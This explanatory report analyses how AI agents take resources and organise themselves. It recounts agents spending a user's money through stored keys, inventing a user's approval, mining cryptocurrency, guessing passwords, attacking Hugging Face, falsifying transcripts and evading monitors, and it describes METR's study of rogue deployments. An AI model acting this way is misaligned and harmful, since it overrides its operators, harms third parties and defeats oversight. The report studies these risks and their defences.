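The Japanese company Rakuten may be seeing something similar. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Rakuten tracks the cost of each task and sends Fable 5 only the work where its extra ability changes the outcome. Rakuten's agents close issues roughly ten times faster than before, yet the company keeps taking on more tasks. Anthropic supplies the model and published this as a customer story, which attributes the increase more to speed than to price. People at Rakuten may also have chosen most of the extra tasks themselves.

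### From saving to taking

So far the agent has spent only its own budget. The argument that it might go further has four premises:

1. The agent's success depends on its spending as well as its results.
2. The agent chooses where work runs.
3. Some resources cost nothing in the agent's own accounts, although someone else pays for them.
4. Nothing stops the agent when it takes them.

Supposedly, the agent will therefore draw on resources that nobody gave it. Suppose the agent in the example finds a key to another department's account and runs both models on it. It now pays only for the two-cent check, so $100 covers 5,000 subtasks. The other department pays 30 cents for each, or $1,500 in all. The agent is now 16 times more efficient in its own accounts, although the real cost of a subtask hasn't changed.

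The argument requires only a measure of cost that leaves something out, so it applies even to an agent that doesn't want power and doesn't dislike its operator. But every premise is open to challenge.

Many agents never see what they cost, because the harness counts the tokens and the provider bills the operator. Kimi K2.5's published reward has no penalty for spending money. Waste also seems to be a common complaint among users. The Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues sorted describe many agents that kept running without making progress.

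Agents can be just as wasteful with cloud accounts. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* (2026) describes an agent that used a high-limit credential to run up a four-figure bill on Amazon's cloud, although some of the exchange with its operator may be fake. An agent that spends its operator's money this freely is unlikely to take someone else's compute to cut costs.

This premise may become truer, though. Arize reports that the models released in July 2026 competed on cost per completed task. A developer that wants to do well on that measure has a reason to reward its models in training for keeping costs down.

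In some harnesses, such as Hermes Agent, the operator normally chooses the model. Even where the agent chooses, picking a cheaper model on the operator's own account takes nothing from anyone. The choice becomes a problem only if the agent can also reach other accounts through a stored key, a shared cluster or a terminal, as many coding agents can.

An operator could charge the agent full price for everything it uses, including shared machines and free trials, so that it would save nothing by using someone else's compute. This works only for resources the operator has thought to price, and the dangerous ones are probably those that nobody is tracking.

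A METR researcher accidentally exposed a key to the organisation's AI models, and hackers used $600,000 worth of credits before anyone caught them. According to The Stack, METR didn't notice the activity because it had free access to the models. An agent's use could have gone unnoticed for the same reason. Billing faults can also hide costs. If a harness charges for a whole session at the parent's rate, the extra cost of running a subagent on a more expensive model won't show up.

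InfoQ (2026) reports that an analyst named Schmidt advises blocking expensive types of cloud machine before giving an agent any autonomy, because an agent that can launch only small machines "caps its own damage". Schmidt also recommends alerts and budget warnings, which help limit the damage but arrive after the agent has taken the resource.

### Caps that move the spending elsewhere

A spending cap on one account can push an agent towards another. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a Codex session that used up its subscription allowance, then wrote a program to carry on through pay-per-use access, using keys for two AI providers from the project's settings file.

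The program ran for about an hour on 19 July. The user's dashboard showed roughly $453 of usage for the day, and three automatic card payments came to $329.25. The agent also used a Google key that served the user's live product, so the user couldn't tell how much of the Google bill came from the agent.

This is one user's account, but it describes quite clearly an agent taking resources. The agent had access to the keys, but the user had not meant it to use them for this. It is very unlikely that the agent was trying to save money, since waiting for the allowance to renew would have been much cheaper. When the cap cut off one resource, the agent found another that would let it continue.

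A cap therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach. Even a budget that each parent divides among its subagents would not have covered those keys. A limit on each agent is also less effective if agents can share their unspent budgets with each other.

### Whether the agent itself would refuse

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the agent has an incentive to take resources, and training might have taught it to leave other people's resources alone. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests this restraint by giving an agent an acceptable tool and an unacceptable one, either of which can complete the task, and then adding pressure such as scarce resources or a deadline. Because both tools work, an agent that picks the unacceptable one can't have needed it.

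There is more evidence on a related question, whether agents will use their operator's resources for somebody else. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ResourceHijackBench, a test of 900 prompts. In one type of attack, an outsider persuades a company's agent to train the outsider's own model on the company's GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The outsider benefits from the GPUs without the agent ever handing over a password.

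Across four models running in OpenClaw, these attacks succeeded 70% to 90% of the time on average, which was 62 to 84 percentage points more often than attempts to obtain the resource directly. The agents were evidently much better at protecting a credential than at checking who would benefit from its use.

*DUMA-Bench* (2026) contains similar cases. In one, a collaborator falsely claims that an engineer has approved an exception to a computing quota. In another, someone presents paid calls to an outside service as "compliance health-checks".

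In both tests, someone else suggests taking the resources, so the tests can't show how often an agent would do so on its own initiative. They are more relevant to deep hierarchies, where the request may come from a parent agent. A subagent that readily uses a company's GPU time for a stranger is unlikely to question a parent that tells it to use another team's machines.

Zeng and colleagues also built a defence called ResGate. A small model works out which resources a request would use, and ordinary program code then compares the requester's authenticated identity with a fixed list of permissions. ResGate cut the success rate of attacks on OpenClaw from 84% to 24%, while the agent's success at authorised work fell from 90% to 89%. Because ResGate checks the request before the agent starts, it would not catch an agent that decided halfway through a permitted job to use someone else's GPUs.

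### An older argument with no cost motive

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different reason to expect agents to acquire resources, now known as *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different goals would find some of the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, more compute helps an agent prove theorems or forecast sales, so a capable agent with either goal has a reason to get more, even if it doesn't care about saving money.

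The two arguments imply different remedies. If an agent takes compute to save money, charging it the full price should stop it. If it takes compute because compute is useful, it may keep taking it at any price it can afford, and a tight budget may make the problem worse.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites two arguments against instrumental convergence. One is that the drives it predicts may be more limited in their timing and strength than the classic accounts suggest. The other is that agents with different goals may just as naturally need different means.

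Alparslan and colleagues also looked for the tendency in a real model. They gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, saved at successive points in its training. Another model judged whether the answers contained the kind of reasoning the theory predicts, such as plans by OLMo to evade shutdown or run copies of itself.

| Point in training | Answers with such reasoning |
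|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from comparisons between answers | 38% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46% |
| Later in reinforcement learning (step 800) | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. The figure ended below where it began, though it should have kept rising if optimising for a goal steadily produced these tendencies. The average score on the judge's continuous scale fell less, from 0.30 after the first stage to 0.22 in the final model.

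These results are weak evidence about agents that take compute. None of the six behaviours in the test was acquiring money or computing power, although hacking and self-copying come close. The model only wrote answers and had no resources it could take. The judging was also unreliable, since at the 46% peak a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers. An agent trained on long jobs that can run short of compute might learn quite different habits.

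### The reported cases

Fable 5.1 invented a quotation from the user so that it could delete a job. Anthropic explains that an experiment needed the computing power the job was using. The user did send a message of approval after Fable 5.1 mentioned the deletion, but not in the words it quoted.

Anthropic doesn't say whose job it was. If it was the user's, Fable 5.1 only moved compute between the user's own jobs. Anthropic's account also doesn't mention a price or budget. The model needed compute to finish the work, which fits instrumental convergence better than the cost argument, though simply trying to complete the task would explain the behavior just as well.

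The case does weaken the objection about barriers, since the approval check didn't stop Fable 5.1.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team about training an agent model called ROME, describes a more dramatic case. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. They included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by running heavy computations.

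The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred over several runs, each time while an agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had issued the commands. It had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a network that lets an outside computer in. The agent had not been asked to do either, and did not need to do either to complete its tasks.

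Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) publicised the story more widely in March. A forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, went further, claiming that the agent had decided money would help with its task. Commenters pointed out that the paper gives no such motive. It calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which could mean either a step towards some goal or a by-product.

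It is uncertain even whether the agent was ROME. The paper describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, so the agent may have been another model that was generating examples for ROME.

One commenter quotes a follow-up statement attributed to Alibaba. In that account, a model was investigating unusual processor use for a security audit and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner so that there would be a suspicious process to examine. If so, the agent wasn't trying to get money. But the statement is second-hand and doesn't fit well with the paper, which reports real mining on GPUs and repeated violations over several runs.

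On any of these readings, saving money was not the motive. *Let It Flow* says that the mining took compute away from training and raised costs.

Training has also taught Claude models to seek credentials. Anthropic found that some training tasks showed Mythos 5.1 a login screen but gave it no password. Training then favoured attempts that guessed common passwords such as "admin123" or, in extreme cases, created new access keys. When Anthropic tested its released models on other tasks with a login screen and no password, all of them looked for a way in every time.

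Anthropic has temporarily removed about half of its computer-use training environments because they either rewarded such hacks or allowed them. The models had practised getting past logins, which can explain their behaviour without assuming that they wanted resources or savings.

Other motives are possible. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

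No public case shows every step from cost pressure to taking someone else's resources. The table compares the four cases where it is clearest which resource or credential was involved.

| Case | Pressure to save money | Who bore the cost | Barrier at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1's deleted job | None reported | Unclear | Approval check, passed with an invented quotation |
| Mining on Alibaba's servers | None reported | The research team | Firewall, which flagged the traffic |
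| Claude models at login screens | None reported | Nobody, since these were tests | Login screen |
| Codex after its limit | A used-up allowance, followed by higher spending | The user, through other accounts | None on the stored keys |

The cost argument is therefore a reasonable prediction without a confirmed example. To test it fairly cheaply, researchers could give an agent enough compute of its own at a visible price and leave another team's idle machines within reach. If the agent used those machines but stopped once they cost the same as its own, saving would be the likely motive. If it left them alone until its own compute ran out, need would be the more likely motive.

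### Authorising what an agent brings back

Whatever the motive, an operator can try to control the moment at which a new resource becomes usable. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, proposed in September that permission to obtain a resource should not include permission to use it. They divide an acquisition into six steps:

1. *Propose*: the control system authorises the intended acquisition.
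2. *Reserve*: it sets aside any money or quota needed.
3. *Dispatch*: it sends the request to the provider.
4. *Quarantine*: it holds whatever comes back where the agent can't use it.
5. *Resolve*: it establishes from the provider's records what the resource can actually do.
6. *Activate*: it makes a fresh decision about whether the agent may use it.

Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. It buys a machine within that budget, but the one delivered comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. The purchase would pass a budget check, but the proposed system would detect the extra powers at the fifth step and refuse to activate the machine.

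In another example, an agent is allowed only one active worker but signs up for four free ones under four different names. The total price is zero, so no spending limit applies. The proposed system traces all four names to the same source and activates only one worker. It also continues to count a credential against the agent's limit if the agent gets its money back but the credential still works.

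The rules can cover combinations as well as single items. An operator could let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. The agent gets a reference to the real credential and never holds the credential itself. The reference works only through a broker, which is software that checks each protected use again.

In tests, the system's rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate trial with real software containers, none of 16 unsafe attempts started a container without authorisation. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases in advance, so the results show that the rules work as designed, but not how the system would fare against an agent looking for a way around it.

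Their safety proofs also assume that every acquisition and every protected use goes through the broker. The mining on Alibaba's servers used GPUs that the team had already provided, so the broker would have had no new resource to quarantine and could have helped only if it also controlled what ran on the GPUs. The Codex session found working keys in a file. To protect them, the user would have had to remember that they were there and move them behind the broker beforehand.

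## Agents that organise with one another without a parent

Every subagent in an agent tree has a parent, and an investigator can read the parent's transcript to learn why the subagent exists. Agents can also organise when none of them has started another. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had launched separately and meant to keep apart found each other through a shared file store. They divided up work, made rules and gave each other orders, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

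A lineage record could have listed all of these agents and shown nothing unusual. Each had a known origin, OpenAI's own testing software, and the record would not have connected them with one another because they organised only through the messages they exchanged.

Most of what is known comes from two reports dated 26 August. OpenAI wrote one about its own incident. METR wrote the other with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after working on OpenAI's premises.

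### How a file store became a message board

During training and testing, OpenAI gave agents access to Artifactory, a store of software packages, so they could install programs without reaching the internet. Many agents shared one store and one login, and nothing hid one agent's activity from the others.

On 8 May, an agent needed files it couldn't access for a spreadsheet task. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own. The shared login already let them write to Artifactory, so they didn't have to hack anything.

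By 26 May, agents had used tips from the notes to reach the internet. In late June, they took administrator control of the store, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day.

The agents had a new message board by 8 July. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. One of them, which later named itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that it could create folders that other agents could see, so it created one whose name was a request for ideas.

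Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The board attracted agents with hopeless tasks. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about

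$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a grader would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified weakness. They spent days trying to fool this grader. OpenAI had set up no such check, so according to METR the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

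### Roles, rules and pressure

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI had part of the name redacted). PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and PHASEONE[big] began to assign work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

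A hierarchy had therefore formed among agents that had not started one another. PHASEONE[big] had less power than a parent because it hadn't launched these agents or written their original tasks. It depended on their willingness to help, and its share of the assignments fell to about 5% once other coordinators took over during the attack.

Agents also developed rules for shared work, using words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner". One team had agreed that only one agent, the owner, could change a shared file. When the file vanished and the owner went quiet, another agent had a replacement ready but first looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar case. It then announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the replacement. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well when an agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and took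 the silence as consent.

Some conventions spread by imitation. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody ever used. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and other agents adopted the practice. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures proved only that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

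Much of the research involved experiments that could ruin the task of the agent running them. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Recruiters could argue that many of these agents had nothing to lose. Agents on the board called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because the imagined grader would find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it.

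An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned anyway and that the result would "save hundreds". In its written reasoning, KAM1196A mentions a gut reluctance to throw away its remaining budget but concludes that it should keep its promise. METR isn't certain that it followed through. Another volunteer announced a test that risked a permanent crash and never reported back, and others soon warned against repeating it.

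Agents could also put their own interests ahead of the group's. The agent that invented one type of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its task, because it judged that the danger to its score outweighed the experiment's value to the other agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs, which might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, an agent that called itself 38148c came across valid credentials for Hugging Face on the open internet and shared them with the other agents. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private files. Another agent repeated the method and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in.

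More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board at that point took part, though some perhaps only briefly. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could assign several motives to one agent, and METR did not check the results in detail.

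| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

If these figures are roughly right, about three quarters of the agents joined without being told to. They read that other agents had made progress and decided to take part, so removing the coordinators might not have kept them out.

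Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know which one. Activity then dropped sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The agents that declined

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes only one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it entirely. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials.

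In one case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed it, 38148C, had apparently also found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. An agent's refusal of one harmful step is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse other harmful steps.

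No agent is known to have alerted a human. METR's search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it ("We can notify? No user."). Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though that were the right place to report them. A subagent in a tree has a parent to report to, and the parent may have a user.

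### Why OpenAI did not notice sooner

OpenAI had most of the evidence. It kept transcripts of the agents' runs, including their written reasoning, and the messages were in its own file store. But it had mostly monitored the reasoning of coding agents used inside the company, rather than that of models in training and testing.

OpenAI's staff nevertheless came across signs of the problem four times.

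| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the store failed, responders found an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared login and resumed testing on 7 July |
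| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The alerts in June and July came from tools that monitor for intrusions and failures, and none of these tools checked for communication between agents. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. The company treated the problem as a software flaw and closed the holes it had found, but the agents had learned to look for each other and soon found another way to communicate.

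The setting also made the behaviour harder to recognise. In a hacking test, an agent that probes a server can look much like an agent doing its job, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

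OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made that assessment when it already knew what to look for.

### Falsified transcripts

The agents also made the records less reliable. They learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, to convince the imagined grader that they had worked honestly. METR found such alterations in at least 96 of its transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts still showed the steps an agent took to set up the deception. However, an investigator could not fully trust the commands shown after those steps.

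The two reports seem to conflict on this point. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Neither report explains the difference. OpenAI's monitors may use a different log, or OpenAI may have meant only attempts to erase earlier entries, which METR also believes failed.

Technical faults removed other evidence. When an agent's isolated environment was reset, the agent lost its recent memory and the matching part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages there that it did not remember sending.

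The agents tried to fool an automated grader, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. METR also found no evidence that they disguised their written reasoning, which is one reason investigators could reconstruct so much.

### The limits of the investigation

METR's team, two of its own staff and Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The quality of OpenAI's response was also out of scope.

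By the end of the first visit, the team had about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The team received a nearly complete set of about 1,200 only for the third visit, in mid-August, and first learned then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. This final set was thorough enough that the team could link 99 of 100 random messages from the board to an agent in it.

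METR could not test how the research model behind most of the attack would have behaved under other conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and blocked access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

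Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, often with large trees of subagents. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but cannot rule this out.

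METR also acknowledges a pressure on its own judgement. Its staff knew while drafting the report that treating the company harshly might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions.

### The public wiki

On 4 September, four researchers reported a second case. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts by agents on public wikis, mostly on a 25-year-old German-language site that people had almost stopped using. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, they used 3,700 names over six weeks, although one agent could have used several.

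The agents were answering timed questions that required web research. They were supposed to have read-only access to web pages, but they found a way to post. They first succeeded on the German wiki on 24 May, and from mid-June used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. When one agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

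Visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI began on 21 June, and the agents' edits almost stopped the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found the wiki and intervened. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, two months later, did not mention the wiki. In Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report.

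The researchers also believe that these were separate groups of agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, objects that OpenAI knew about the wiki and kept it out of METR's investigation. The period that METR could examine began four days after the main wiki activity ended. OpenAI said it chose that start date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. That may well be the reason, but outside investigators still could not compare the two cases.

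Mowshowitz also thinks the "zz" at the start of messages in Artifactory came from the wiki. According to METR's simpler explanation, agents read the store with a tool that listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so messages that began with "zz" came first. The similar names are therefore weak evidence of a link between the groups.

Even if the groups never had any contact, the wiki weakens OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers, because the wiki agents had ordinary research questions. But they too had a strong incentive to share, since their time limits were severe, sometimes only about a minute per answer.

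More sites soon turned up. Nolan (2026) reported the first dozen on 9 September in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds are just a handful of posts. Much of the activity lacks independent confirmation, and the volunteers often can't tell which company ran the agents.

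OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out a policy for disclosing such behaviour and includes six reports on cases from the previous six months. METR, citing the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects agents to invent such channels more often as they become more capable.

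### What carries over to agent trees

The message boards and authorised agent trees may come from the same training. OpenAI trains its models to start subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes that agents extended this habit to improvised channels, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. During one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A developer that trains a model to work well with subagents may therefore also be teaching it to look for collaborators it was not assigned.

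Subagents in a tree could use the same kind of channel. They often work on shared files. Carlini's compiler agents, for example, claimed tasks through a shared folder, with permission. Two subagents could leave each other notes in such a folder, and a parent that read only their final reports would not know. The lineage record would still be correct, but it would not show that the two were coordinating.

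METR notes that the agents on the board may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Claude Code can mark a parent's message as coming from an agent and not from the user, but only if the message passes through Claude Code. A request hidden in a folder name reaches the agent as ordinary command output.

The scale of OpenAI's case carries over less well to ordinary use. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running at once, many with impossible tasks, and found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Twenty subagents that finish a coding job in an hour have far less time and reason to seek out other agents. Customer products also have more safeguards. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and harness of its Codex product could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by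 more than 99%.

A tree is also easier to shut down, at least when the first agent and all its subagents run in one program. The message board had no first agent to stop, and what the agents using it had learned remained in the store after they were gone. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left there, and used them to regain administrator access.

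## Whether self-built organisations could lead to catastrophe

The attack on Hugging Face lasted only days, and the agents behind it were mainly trying to score better on a test. The argument that self-built organisations could do far greater damage has five steps: agents start other agents that nobody knows about; the group keeps running; it obtains the computing power, money and access it needs; it pursues something its operators would reject; and nobody stops it in time.

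Each step has a partial precedent from 2026, but no known group of agents has taken all five.

| Step | What has happened | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start others that nobody knows about | Fable 5.1 tried to start an agent with its checks off, and a safeguard blocked it | An agent succeeds and nobody finds out |
| The group keeps running | Agents at OpenAI had a new message board two days after a reset erased the old one | A group survives a determined attempt to shut it down |
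| It obtains what it needs | A Codex agent spent a user's money through stored keys | A group supports itself without its operator's computers |
| It pursues something its operators would reject | Hundreds of agents attacked a company to cheat on a test | A group works towards long-term power |
| Nobody stops it in time | OpenAI saw three warning signs before it stopped the tests | People try hard to stop a group and fail |

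These precedents come from different models and settings, whereas a catastrophe would need one group to manage every step. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of happening once the steps before it have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is then

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

If better models raised each chance to 80%, the result would be

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

The percentages are invented, but they help explain why people who agree about today's agents can disagree sharply about next year's. A single skill, such as planning carefully over several weeks, would help a group with almost every step. The overall risk could therefore grow tenfold while each step became only moderately easier.

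To cause a catastrophe, a group that completed the sequence would still need control of something that can do enormous harm, such as an AI company's research or a country's infrastructure.

### METR's study of rogue deployments

The most thorough evidence on the early steps comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. It assesses whether agents inside AI companies could start a *rogue deployment*, which METR defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission".

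This definition depends on human knowledge and permission, not on the agents' motives. An orphaned subagent that everyone had forgotten would arguably count, even if it were only tidying files. The 70 subagents that Claude Code started for one search would not count, because the user switched on the setting that allowed them. OpenAI's 1,200 agents are a borderline case, because OpenAI launched all of them but nobody permitted them to organise.

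Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models because an agent's chances of success depend on the company's security as well as the agent's abilities. It grouped the evidence under means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

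The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives two examples. In the first, a METR researcher compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models could barely tell which were which. In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing over four runs. This suggests that a group of such agents would have struggled to pay for its own computing.

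The evidence on motive mostly concerns cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. On another task, it was told to use a particular OpenAI model, but the account provided had no credit left. It reasoned that the scorer checked only the output, then searched online for a free model and used that instead. 80,000 Hours considers limits on computing power the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment, because extra compute could help it finish its task. This motive is closer to the Codex agent's behaviour than to the argument about saving money.

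METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This matters for the second step, in which the group keeps running, because an agent that takes compute to finish a task has no obvious reason to maintain a secret deployment after the task ends. The message board at OpenAI makes this less reassuring, because the board's research projects continued after many of the agents working on them had stopped.

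Agents also had opportunities, because they often had the same permissions as the employees who ran them and monitoring didn't cover everything they could start. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not read Rein's notes and brainstorming, and METR believes they would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been able to. This difference matters because, on hard tasks, the most capable models still had to write out their reasoning where a monitor could read it.

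METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. According to 80,000 Hours, the gap that Rein found at Anthropic would have given an agent only enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model.

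### Why starting is easier than lasting

Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a hostile Claude within a few days, or weeks at most, even though its monitors would probably miss any particular action. The reason is that a deployment has to take many suspicious actions to achieve much. If a monitor caught only one such action in 20, a group that needed 60 of them would escape notice with probability

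$$0.95^{60} \approx 5\%$$

The group would also have to keep its credentials working, create backups and leave cloud logs and billing records that were consistent with each other. The agents METR studied made obvious mistakes at this sort of work. Some disguised their commands in ways that made the commands more noticeable.

The 5% figure assumes that the monitor has an independent chance to notice each action. But if an agent found one method that the monitor always missed, it could use that method 60 times with no more risk than using it once. The protection therefore depends partly on agents being bad at recognising which methods work. Anthropic's models were bad at this in early 2026, but the protection may weaken because AI companies are trying to improve this kind of judgement.

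Some barriers would remain even if the agent made no mistakes. To run itself outside the company, a group of agents would need the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. As of May, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, so an agent with one employee's permissions would still have had to deceive or persuade somebody else.

METR's independence had limits. Any company could withdraw from the study without the public learning of it, and participants could redact their private information. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

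### What has changed since March

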